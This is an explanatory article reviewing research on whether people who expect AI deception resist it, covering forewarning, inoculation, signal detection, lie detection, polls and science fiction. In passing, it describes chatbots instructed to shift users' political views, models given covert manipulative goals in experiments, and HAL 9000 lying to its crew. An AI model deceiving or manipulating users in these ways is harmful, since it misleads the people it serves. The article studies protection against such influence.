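# Does Expecting AI Deception Protect People From It?

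## What the question asks and how protection is measured

AI systems that converse in ordinary language can change what people believe and do, and some mislead their users, either because an operator has instructed them to or because of something in their training. Most people met this idea in fiction before they met it in a product. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, lies to its crew and kills most of them. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. It seems natural to expect people raised on such stories to be hard to fool. Psychologists who study persuasion, security teams that train office workers to spot fraudulent email, and agencies that run fraud-awareness campaigns have all tested parts of this idea. Most recently, experimenters have tested it by warning people about chatbots and then having the chatbots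 argue with them.

Many people use AI for information even though they say they distrust it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76 percent of American adults said they can trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, yet 51 percent had used AI tools to research something they were curious about. Distrust on this scale also doesn't stop chatbots from changing minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to shift their views, and those who saw no warning moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. That is a rough before-and-after figure with a wide margin of error, but even these participants had presumably already come across the idea that AI could be dangerous. Distrust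 may still offer some protection, since Orchinik and Rand cite earlier experiments in which people who distrusted AI moved less than others. However, people who distrust AI probably differ from the rest in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show that distrust caused the smaller shift.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is the broadest of the three terms. In the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use it for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that works by deliberately causing a false belief. A chatbot persuades if it presents good evidence for a housing reform, manipulates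 if it plays on a tenant's panic to stop them thinking, and deceives if it invents a statistic.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the definition affects how much expecting it could help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, and others that treat it as a kind of trickery or pressure. If all manipulation were hidden influence, noticing it would be a complete defence. But people also call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, and the target usually notices these. A parent can notice that a teenager is nagging for a new phone and still give in. Expecting manipulation should therefore help most against tricks, and it is much less clear why it should help against pressure.

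### Four things "expecting deception" can mean

Ambient expectation is the vaguest kind. It is the general belief, picked up from stories, news and talk, that AI systems may deceive people, and it isn't tied to a particular time, source or topic. It also reaches many people who don't seek it out. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 Hungarian students, 45 of whom did not like science fiction. When asked to imagine a bad future with AI, many first pictured the Terminator. Most of the students used the films as illustrations, not forecasts, so being able to picture a treacherous machine is not the same as expecting one.

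A general warning is more direct, because people receive it when they are about to use an AI system. Just before the conversation, Orchinik and Rand showed participants a short text explaining that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can present information selectively and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

A specific warning at the moment of risk also tells people what this particular system is trying to do. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, some participants also read which side the AI had been instructed to argue. For example, they read that it would try to make them agree that the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. This kind of notice is an intent disclosure, which reveals what someone has instructed an AI system to make the user believe or do.

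Practised training requires effort from the learner. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), participants read about 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in false claims, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. They then tried to identify these strategies in three examples and received feedback on their answers.

Cultural familiarity gives people an ambient expectation of deception and very little else. Film viewers get no warning at the moment of risk, no information about which side a particular chatbot is arguing, and no feedback on their answers. The machines in the best-known stories also mostly revolt by force, which is poor preparation for a polite assistant that leaves out half the evidence. HAL, which lies in a calm and helpful voice, is a more useful example than the Terminator. Even solid evidence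 that warnings or training work therefore doesn't automatically apply to people who have only seen the films.

### Forewarning, inoculation and persuasion knowledge

Three research traditions supply most of the vocabulary, and most of the older evidence.

Forewarning means telling people, before a message arrives, that someone will try to influence or deceive them. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled the experiments on forewarning and distinguished warnings that announce an intent to persuade from warnings that give the topic and the side the speaker will take. They included only studies in which participants expected a specific appeal within 15 minutes. Their review therefore doesn't cover people who expect AI deception because of something like watching *The Terminator* as a child, years before using a chatbot.

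Inoculation, or prebunking, shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique, together with a rebuttal, so that they resist the technique later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. His version protected a particular attitude by exposing people to weak arguments against it. Newer versions aim to protect people against a technique in any context. Many are online games in which players encounter common misinformation tricks.

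Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them and of how they are doing it. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that consumers build up this knowledge and use it to cope with advertisers and salespeople. Isaac and Calder (2025) review the research since then in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, and describe persuasion knowledge as covering both familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. The same distinction applies to AI, since science fiction gives its audience many assumptions about what a hostile AI wants but hardly any familiarity with the tactics a chatbot would use on them.

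### Four outcomes that a study can measure

"Protection", like "expectation", can mean several things. To test whether a warning worked, a researcher can measure what people know, what they recognise, what they come to believe or what they do.

Knowledge here means knowing that AI deception happens and roughly what forms it takes. Surveys often ask people to rate their own knowledge. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70 percent of Americans call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. Recognition means spotting deception in a given case. Self-assessment is an unreliable measure of both. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 56 percent were confident that they could tell a real video or recording from an AI fake, while 28 percent had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated, a figure that excludes anyone who never found out.

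Belief change is how far an opinion moves, and researchers usually measure it by asking the same question before and after a message. Behaviour is what the person then does, such as clicking, paying, signing or donating. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. People rated their position on a question of policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, talked to a model with a covert goal (or, in the control group, read information cards), and rated it again. They then received two requests, one for a commitment in principle and one involving money. Susceptibility is how far people's beliefs and actions move in the direction the deceiver wants.

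A person can achieve one of these outcomes without achieving the next. Someone may know that criminals clone voices but not think of it when a sobbing caller sounds like their daughter. Someone may recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it, or doubt a demand for payment but pay because refusing feels riskier. People can also avoid harm without recognising deception. A clerk who never clicks on links in email is safe from a good deal of phishing (fraudulent email that poses as coming from a trustworthy sender), even if the clerk never identifies any of it.

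Phishing researchers have gone furthest in measuring recognition separately from behaviour. Canfield (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, gave people two tasks: deciding whether an email was phishing, and deciding what to do with it. Performance differed between the tasks. Participants behaved cautiously, but their ability to detect phishing was so limited that they remained vulnerable. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It’s the deceiver and the receiver*, built a similar 40-email test in which people judge how malicious each message is and choose whether to keep it, delete it or investigate further. Some of the emails are genuine, so the test also identifies people who delete legitimate messages. A training course that improves quiz scores may therefore not change how often people click, and a fall in clicking may mean only that staff are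 avoiding emails in general.

### Suspicion and discernment

That last possibility is the main problem in measuring protection, because anyone can avoid all deception by believing nothing, but they would also reject every true and useful message. Ideally, people would gain discernment, the ability to tell deceptive messages from honest ones, rather than come to distrust both.

Signal detection theory can measure a reader's skill at telling deceptive messages from honest ones separately from the reader's threshold for rejecting a message. It assumes that every message arouses some degree of suspicion. Deceptive messages arouse more on average, but wording, memory and mood blur the difference, so the two kinds of message form overlapping bell curves along a scale of suspicion. Skill, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations.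 At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reader is guessing. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reader rejects a message, and a neutral threshold sits midway between the curves. Rejecting a deceptive message is called a hit, and rejecting an honest one is called a false alarm. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) use the same method in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, with truth as the thing to detect, and stress that the threshold can change while skill stays the same.

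If c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x, then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c) and false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

Suppose three readers each receive the same hypothetical inbox of 1,000 messages, 50 of them deceptive. The first has modest skill and a neutral threshold. The second has the same skill but has grown more suspicious, which lowers their threshold by half a standard deviation (c = −0.5). The third has a neutral threshold and twice the skill of the other two.

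| Reader | d′ | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Deceptive messages caught (of 50) | Honest messages rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest skill | 1 | 69% | 31% | about 35 | about 293 |
| Same skill, more suspicious | 1 | 84% | 50% | 42 | 475 |
| More skilled | 2 | 84% | 16% | 42 | about 151 |

The suspicious reader and the skilled reader catch the same 42 deceptions, but the suspicious reader also rejects half of all honest messages. An experimenter who tested them only on deceptive messages would miss this and conclude that they were equally well protected. Because deception is rare in this inbox, as it is in most, only about one in twelve of the messages the suspicious reader rejects is deceptive, compared with more than one in five for the skilled reader.

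The suspicious reader rejects roughly 25 more honest messages than the modest reader for each extra deception caught. That is worthwhile if the honest messages are newsletters and the deception would empty a company's bank account. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, reached a similar conclusion for phishing: interventions aimed at response bias, the general leaning towards one answer, had a greater net benefit than interventions aimed at skill. The trade-off is worse when the honest messages matter. A patient who learns to dismiss everything a medical chatbot writes loses the correct advice along with the wrong.

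The distinction has already changed how researchers interpret their results. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of two inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, and found that where the true and false items were comparable, players had become more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), a larger reanalysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, found better discrimination with no general rise in suspicion. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but it does not change the fact that a study that tested people only on false items cannot show whether they became more discerning or just more suspicious.

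Even when a study includes both true and false items, its result can depend on how it measures discernment. Guo and colleagues had 749 Americans rate the believability of true claims and AI-written false ones, and measured discernment as the gap between the two average ratings. Their training, which included a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false, did not change belief in true claims. It did not significantly widen the gap overall, but it did for claims on unfamiliar topics. On a secondary measure, the chance that a participant ranked a true claim above a false one was 80 percent with training and 76 percent without, a borderline significant difference. Any gain from the training is therefore small on average and mostly limited to unfamiliar topics.

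The value of d′ depends on both the reader and the messages, and the sender controls the messages. If deceivers learn to write messages that look more like honest ones, the curves overlap more, and the skilled reader's d′ can fall from 2 to 1 even though the reader is no less skilled. A wary public gives deceivers a reason to try this. A scammer can drop a story that no longer gets replies, and a developer who trains an AI system on whether people comply could unintentionally push it in the same direction. This leaves two questions that need different evidence. Does expecting AI deception protect people from it? And do deceivers, human or artificial, adapt to people who expect it by turning to methods that are harder to notice?

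## Laboratory studies of warnings and suspicion

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tested how warnings affect persuasion. In most of these experiments, participants learn that they are about to hear an argument against something they believe, and they hear it within minutes. The experimenter then compares their opinions with those of people who heard the same message without a warning.

### When a warning creates resistance

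The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published two experiments in 1977 that show where the resistance comes from. They told participants the topic and position of an expert's upcoming message and had them write down their thoughts while they waited. The participants used the time to think of objections and bolster their own views. The message then backfired. By Wood and Quinn's calculation, it left them about three-quarters of a standard deviation further from the expert's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

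Most warnings have a smaller effect than this. The table gives averages from Wood and Quinn's two meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies). The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average opinions, in standard deviations. A negative d means the warned group agreed with the message less than the comparison group did.

| Situation | Effect of the warning (d) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
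| After the message, compared with unwarned people who heard it | −0.38 | 17 |
| The same, when the topic affects participants personally | −0.92 | 6 |
| The same, when it affects them little | −0.01 | 6 |
| The same, with an unrelated task between warning and message | 0.20 (not significant) | 3 |
| After the message, compared with people who heard nothing | 0.21 | 7 |
| Before the message | 0.37 | 20 |
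| The same, when the speaker is an expert | 0.71 | 12 |
| The same, when the speaker is a peer | −0.04 | 3 |
| After the experimenter cancels the message | 0.08 | 7 |

An effect of −0.38 means that the average warned participant agreed with the message less than about 65 percent of unwarned participants did. The reduction is useful but incomplete. In the seven studies that compared warned participants with people who heard no message, the warned participants still moved towards the message by about 0.21, although the results varied so much that the true average could be zero. In one of these studies, a 1986 experiment by Fukada, the warned group finished 0.54 below the unwarned group and 0.85 above the people who heard no message, so the warning removed roughly two-fifths of the message's effect.

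Warnings worked much better when people cared about the topic. Several experimenters told students about an unwelcome university policy, such as a compulsory final exam, and varied whether it would start immediately or years later. Students facing an immediate change resisted strongly after a warning, but the warning made no difference on average for those with nothing at stake. Warnings seem to work by turning people's thinking about an issue against the speaker, so they have little effect on people who have no reason to think hard about it.

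When experimenters distracted participants with an unrelated task, such as word or arithmetic problems, between the warning and the message, warned people no longer resisted more than unwarned people. In three other studies, participants had a short questionnaire and a delay of five to ten minutes instead. The average effect was again close to zero, though individual results ranged from 0.41 towards the message to 0.76 away from it. Both sets of studies are small, but if a few minutes of puzzles can cancel the effect of a warning, a film seen in childhood seems unlikely to work in the same way.

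Warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade produced about as much resistance (−0.45) as warnings that gave the topic and the side (−0.42). This result is more encouraging for a general expectation of deception. People can apparently argue with a message as it arrives, without knowing the topic in advance, if they have just learned that someone wants to change their mind.

These findings do not show that warned people reject the right messages. The experiments measured how much opinions changed, so a student who resisted a sound argument counted as protected. Wood and Quinn also checked whether the strength of the arguments changed the effect of a warning. They found no significant difference, though with so few studies they could easily have missed a real one. Still, the result gives no sign that warnings help people sort good arguments from bad ones.

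### Agreeing before the message arrives

On average, people who have been warned about a message but have not yet received it move towards the position it argues for. The shift was large when the speaker was an expert (0.71) and larger (0.88) when participants learned that the message had convinced earlier audiences.

In 1965, William McGuire and Susan Millman proposed that people who expect to lose an argument change their minds early to avoid feeling gullible later. The evidence mostly fits. The shift nearly vanished when experimenters cancelled the message, so participants had not come to believe the other side. Two findings count against the rival explanation that people move to the middle of the scale to look reasonable. Warnings that gave the topic but not the side had no clear effect, and people who expected to discuss their views in public shifted no more than those who expected only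 to fill in a questionnaire. Self-esteem also seems to matter, as McGuire and Millman's explanation would predict. In *Anticipatory attitude change as a function of self-esteem and issue familiarity* (1972), people with high self-esteem generally shifted more than people with low self-esteem, though only on familiar issues.

According to *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals* (Quinn and Wood, 2004), a warning can make people more susceptible if it stresses how gullible they are. It works better if it focuses on a threat to their opinions rather than their self-image, and gets them to think about the specific issue without distraction. Describing an AI system as a superhuman persuader could therefore be a poor way to warn people about it. The damage may be small, though, because agreement that develops before the message tends to disappear once the message arrives.

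### Inoculation: practice against weak attacks

McGuire thought that people needed practice as well as a warning. His experiments in the early 1960s used beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for the belief, while others read weak arguments against it, with refutations. When everyone later faced a stronger attack, those who had read the refutations held on to their belief better than those who had read only supportive arguments. People seem to be easily talked out of a belief they have never heard challenged, even if they have many reasons for it.

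In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the research on inoculation. Inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people with no preparation (d = 0.43) and better than people who had received supportive arguments (d = 0.22). The protection also extended to arguments that the inoculation had not covered. The gain over no preparation is similar to the effect of a forewarning, but the two figures come from different experiments, so comparing them can't show which method works better.

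Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies McGuire's distinction to teaching people about AI. Komissarov argues that telling students that chatbots invent facts resembles a supportive defence, and that students who have been fooled by an invented fact should resist better than students who have only heard about the problem. Komissarov bases the argument on research outside AI and informal classroom observation, and describes its application to AI as untested. If the argument is right, people whose knowledge of AI deception comes from news and films have had the weaker kind of preparation.

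In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) used the newer, technique-based kind of inoculation. They made five short videos about techniques common in misinformation, such as emotional language and scapegoating. Komissarov describes a field test in which the videos ran as YouTube advertisements to an audience of about 5.4 million, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. The test measured whether viewers could recognize a technique, which is not enough to tell whether a story is false, because true stories can use emotional language too.

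### Better judgement or more distrust

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises five studies in which Pennycook and colleagues tested whether helping people spot a manipulation technique also helps them judge what is true. The 7,286 participants saw true and false headlines, some with emotionally manipulative wording. Inoculation helped them identify the manipulation but not tell true headlines from false ones. Their judgement of truth improved only when the inoculation came with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether a claim is accurate.

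That makes sense if people judge whether a message is manipulative separately from whether it is true. Emotional wording is evidence of falsehood only where it is more common in false claims than in true ones. The result also matters for AI because a chatbot can mislead people in calm prose, and training in spotting emotional language would not help them detect that.

Larger meta-analyses have found more favourable results for inoculation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu et al., 2023) combined 42 studies. Inoculated participants found misinformation less credible (d = −0.36) and genuine information more credible (d = 0.20), so inoculation did not make them more distrustful of all information. However, it did not significantly reduce their intention to share misinformation, so better judgement may do little to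 change what people share.

The reanalysis of 33 experiments by Simchon and colleagues found that both games and videos improved discrimination without adding suspicion, which supports the favourable view. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, accepts that this is strong evidence but points out that all 33 experiments come from the researchers' own extended group. If the experiments share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't remove it. For example, their false items might carry unrealistically obvious signs of being false, and participants could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. The headline studies give some support to this concern, because they varied wording and truth separately and the benefit of inoculation alone disappeared.

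Stafford also contrasts the 33 experiments with an independent study, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), which tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The study found that all three lowered belief in true information as well as false information.

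This is weaker evidence against inoculation than it looks, because fact-checks and news coverage aren't inoculation in the usual sense. It raises more doubt about whether ambient expectation protects people. News coverage of misinformation is close to the way most people hear about AI deception. They learn that it is common but get no practice in detecting it. In these experiments, that kind of exposure made people doubt true statements as well as false ones.

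Training can help people without making them cynical, but the benefit may be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy improved participants' judgement of false statements that favoured delaying climate action, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It made practically no difference to their judgement of true statements, or of false statements that supported action.

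AI systems can also write the inoculation material. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, ran an experiment with 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The treatment group read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot that refuted rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, while the control group received AI-generated material on other aspects of voting. Everyone then read two real published articles repeating these rumours, for example that thousands of non-citizens were registered to vote in Nevada.

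The prebunking lowered confidence in the false rumours, both immediately and when the researchers interviewed 4,385 participants again after the election. Participants also became less confident in rumours that their own prebunking had not addressed. A static article reduced belief about as well as a chatbot did, but only a tenth of participants received the article, so the study could have missed a small difference. Trust in elections rose before the vote, but the gain shrank afterwards.

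Higher trust in elections suggests that the prebunking did not make people cynical about everything, but it doesn't show whether they became more discerning. The main outcomes were belief in false rumours and trust in elections, and a voter who had become readier to dismiss any allegation of fraud, true or false, would have improved on both.

### Suspicion and lie detection

Researchers have measured for decades how often people believe lies and how often they doubt true statements. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 reports covering 24,483 people who had judged, without special aids, whether others were lying. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They correctly classified 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies, because they tended to believe people.

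In the terms of signal detection theory, these averages correspond to a skill, d′, of about 0.2, a fifth of that of the modestly skilled reader in the inbox example. With so little skill, suspicion can hardly help. Suppose the average judge becomes more suspicious and lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation. The formulas then give the following:

| Judge | Lies caught | Honest statements rejected | Overall accuracy if half are lies | Overall accuracy if 1 in 20 is a lie |
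|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 39% | 54% | 60% |
| Same skill, more suspicious | 66% | 59% | 54% | 42% |

A suspicious judge catches far more lies but is no more accurate overall in a typical experiment, where about half the statements are lies. Where most people are honest, the judge is much less accurate than before becoming suspicious.

In experiments that deliberately make people suspicious, greater suspicion tends to help them catch more lies but also makes them wrongly doubt more honest speakers, as Rachel Kim and Timothy Levine found in 2011. A 1990 experiment with dating couples, by Steven McCornack and Levine, suggested that moderate suspicion could improve accuracy in people who were already distrustful by temperament. However, there is little sign that simply telling people to be suspicious makes them good at detecting lies.

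Levine's truth-default theory (2014) holds that people usually accept what they hear without considering deception, unless something triggers suspicion: an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, or a tip from someone else. If the trigger is too weak, they go back to believing the speaker. Levine argues that this default serves people well because most of what others tell them is true and checking everything would be exhausting.

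Under the theory, a warning can trigger suspicion because it is a tip from someone else. The theory also suggests why an ambient expectation of deception might protect people so little. A person can agree that AI systems sometimes deceive people and still read a chatbot's answer without thinking of deception, because nothing in the answer triggers the thought. A fluent, friendly reply that fits what the reader already knows avoids most of the triggers on Levine's list.

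A speaker's manner is a poor guide for people who have become suspicious, because some honest people look nervous and some liars don't. Outside information works better. When Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie in their own lives, most described evidence, a third party or a confession, often well after the lie. This suggests that a suspicious person should check the claim with another source instead of studying the message for signs of dishonesty. The standard lie-detection task gives people no opportunity to check, so it doesn't measure whether they would.

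### What a short task leaves out

In the standard task, experimenters also tell people to look for lies, a step that truth-default theory predicts they will skip in ordinary life. The 54 percent figure therefore describes people who are already considering deception. Misinformation experiments in which participants rate the truth of one headline after another have the same problem. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday or understand a diagnosis has another goal, and no experimenter asks them whether each answer is honest.

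The other large gap is in long-term follow-up. Among the forewarning studies that Wood and Quinn reviewed, only one set of usable measurements was taken as late as two weeks afterwards. The election experiment with AI-written prebunking followed people for longer, past polling day, but still only for a few weeks. None of these studies can show how much of a warning's effect remains after years, or after hundreds of harmless conversations with the same system.

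The older experiments also used messages, such as recorded speeches, that could not adapt to a listener's objections. A human fraudster or a chatbot can answer an objection, change the subject or wait for a better moment, and recent experiments with warnings about persuasive chatbots let the chatbot do this. Laboratory participants also rarely risk losing their savings or a relationship. Higher stakes could make warnings more effective, as they did for the students facing an examination, but they also bring fear and urgency, which may make it harder to think.

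### The belief that warnings are for other people

Outside the laboratory, people also have to decide that a warning applies to them, and many don't. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Many later studies have found the same effect. A person with this belief can fully agree with a warning about AI deception but think it applies to other people, such as their parents.

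Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested how to overcome this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to ask whether an advertisement's authority figure was a real expert on the product or a sham one, such as an actor dressed for the part. Trained students found advertisements with sham experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive, so they had learned to tell the two apart, not just to distrust advertisements. The effect also carried over to new examples and lasted beyond the laboratory session.

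In the last of the three studies, some students read that they too were vulnerable to deceptive advertising. Others first judged an advertisement and then learned that its sham expert had fooled them. Showing students their own mistake produced much stronger resistance than only telling them they were vulnerable. Students could accept the statement as a fact about people in general, but it was harder to see a mistake they had just made that way.

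This result is in some tension with Quinn and Wood's advice not to stress gullibility. The difference may be that Sagarin's students learned both that they had been fooled and a rule for avoiding it, which was to check whether the expert is real. Participants who only expected an expert to defeat them had no such rule, and agreeing early was an easy way to protect their pride. A demonstration that embarrasses people without teaching them what they missed could therefore backfire, though these studies did not test that directly.

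## Surveys of what people expect from AI and what films teach them

The belief that AI systems may deceive people can protect only those who hold it. Polls clearly show that many people are uneasy about AI, but it is much less clear that they expect AI systems to deceive them.

### What people worry about

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned and only 9 percent were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and has barely moved since. *The Terminator* was already almost forty years old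 when concern jumped, so new products and the news about them probably explain the rise better than films do.

Concern about AI can be about many things besides deception. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked 5,023 adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57 percent rated them high or very high. That group then explained their main reason in their own words. The most common worry, at 27 percent, was that AI would erode human skills and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Another 18 percent mentioned harm to accurate information, 17 percent mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent mentioned crime and other malicious uses. As shares of all adults, the last three figures are about 10, 10 and 6 percent.

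These figures are too low to serve as estimates of how many people expect deception, because respondents gave only their main reason. A parent who worries most that children will stop thinking for themselves may also believe that chatbots lie. But even the answers about information and crime don't clearly describe deceptive AI systems. The ones that Kennedy and colleagues quote are about misinformation spreading faster and criminals faking people's voices, where a person uses AI to deceive others.

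In a Scripps News poll (Rafferty, 2026), 43 percent of voters said AI political ads had fooled them during the 2026 campaign. That experience could teach someone to doubt videos of politicians, but it wouldn't necessarily make them doubt a chatbot's summary of a politician's record.

Other polls cover the companies or the pace of development. Most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's best interests, according to Johnson's opinion article *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. The share was 64 percent in an October poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) and 63 percent in a February survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*. Distrust of the companies comes closest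 to an expectation of deception, because people who distrust a company can look for its motive to deceive them. But someone can think AI executives are reckless and still accept a chatbot's mortgage advice without question.

Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57 percent of Americans who get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Seeing these errors could make people more careful, but if they think the errors are honest, the experience prepares them for mistakes rather than deception. They might check a date or a statistic but never ask which facts the chatbot left out.

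These figures all come from the United States, and none measures whether people expect an AI system to deceive or manipulate them. Widespread unease about AI is well established there, but it is still an assumption that many people expect deception.

### Worried people use AI anyway

Gottfried and colleagues asked the same 5,119 adults about their opinions and their habits, which makes the two easier to compare.

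| Opinion or habit, February 2026 | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Think AI will make their personal information less secure | 71% |
| Think AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years | 40% |
| Read AI summaries at the top of search results | 60% |
| Use chatbots | 49% |
| Use chatbots to search for information | 42% |
| Use chatbots every day | 24% |
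| Use chatbots for medical advice | 20% |
| Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |

The totals give only a minimum for how many worried people use AI. If 71 percent of adults expect AI to make their data less secure and 49 percent use chatbots, then at least 20 percent are in both groups, or about two-fifths of all chatbot users. By the same arithmetic, at least half of the people who read AI search summaries share the worry about their data. The real overlap is probably larger, since these minimums assume that everyone without the worry uses AI.

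Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI, with 48 percent expecting it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Yet 57 percent of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, about twice the share among older adults. Chatbot use has also grown since 2024, when 33 percent of adults reported using chatbots, while concern has stayed level. Pew worded the 2024 question slightly differently.

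People also seem happier with their own chatbot than with AI in general. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 28 percent of adults thought that using chatbots helped keep them informed, and 5 percent thought it hurt. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so a majority of users think chatbots help keep them informed. These users probably don't start each conversation expecting to be misled.

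Similarly, 40 percent expected AI to have a bad effect on society, but only 31 percent expected it to have a bad effect on them. This fits the third-person effect but isn't strong evidence for it, because some harms, such as job losses, really would fall on only some people.

*Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), an August poll from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found high levels of concern alongside regular use, including for questions about health and household budgets. The group's October poll, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), found that 46 percent viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. Some of that shift may be sampling error, but if it is real, general opinion of AI can change much faster than a belief that people absorbed from stories over many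 years.

Some people may be avoiding AI for sensitive subjects. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8 percent of adults had done so. That could reflect caution, but it could equally reflect habit or a lack of interest in the elections. Avoiding AI is also becoming harder because people now see AI summaries in search results without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of adults came across these summaries at least sometimes.

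### Do films make people wary?

Few Americans think of science fiction first when they think of AI. In *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), about three in ten respondents named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The question asked about technology, which probably led people towards products. The Hungarian students in Vicsek and Pinter's interviews thought of the Terminator more readily, but they were asked to imagine a bad future.

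Cultivation theory explains how stories could still affect people who don't have them in mind. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to describe the slow influence of television. They argued that heavy viewers come to see the real world as more like the world on screen, because the same patterns appear in programme after programme. For example, someone who watches a lot of violent television might overestimate the risk of violence in their own town. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres. If most machines in science fiction are treacherous, the theory predicts that fans of the genre will be warier of AI than other people.

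The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter looked for such an effect on opinions about autonomous weapons, and summarised their findings for the website Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and found that calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition. They also asked participants which science fiction films and programmes they had seen. Half got this question before the questions about weapons, and half got it afterwards. If thinking about killer robots on screen makes people more hostile to real ones, the first group should have been more opposed, but overall there was no significant difference.

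However, people who had seen many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the gap was wider when the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter varied the order of the questions, so being reminded of the films may well have caused the extra opposition. But they couldn't vary how many films people had seen, so they can't show that watching them caused the rest of the gap. Few participants mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears in their own words.

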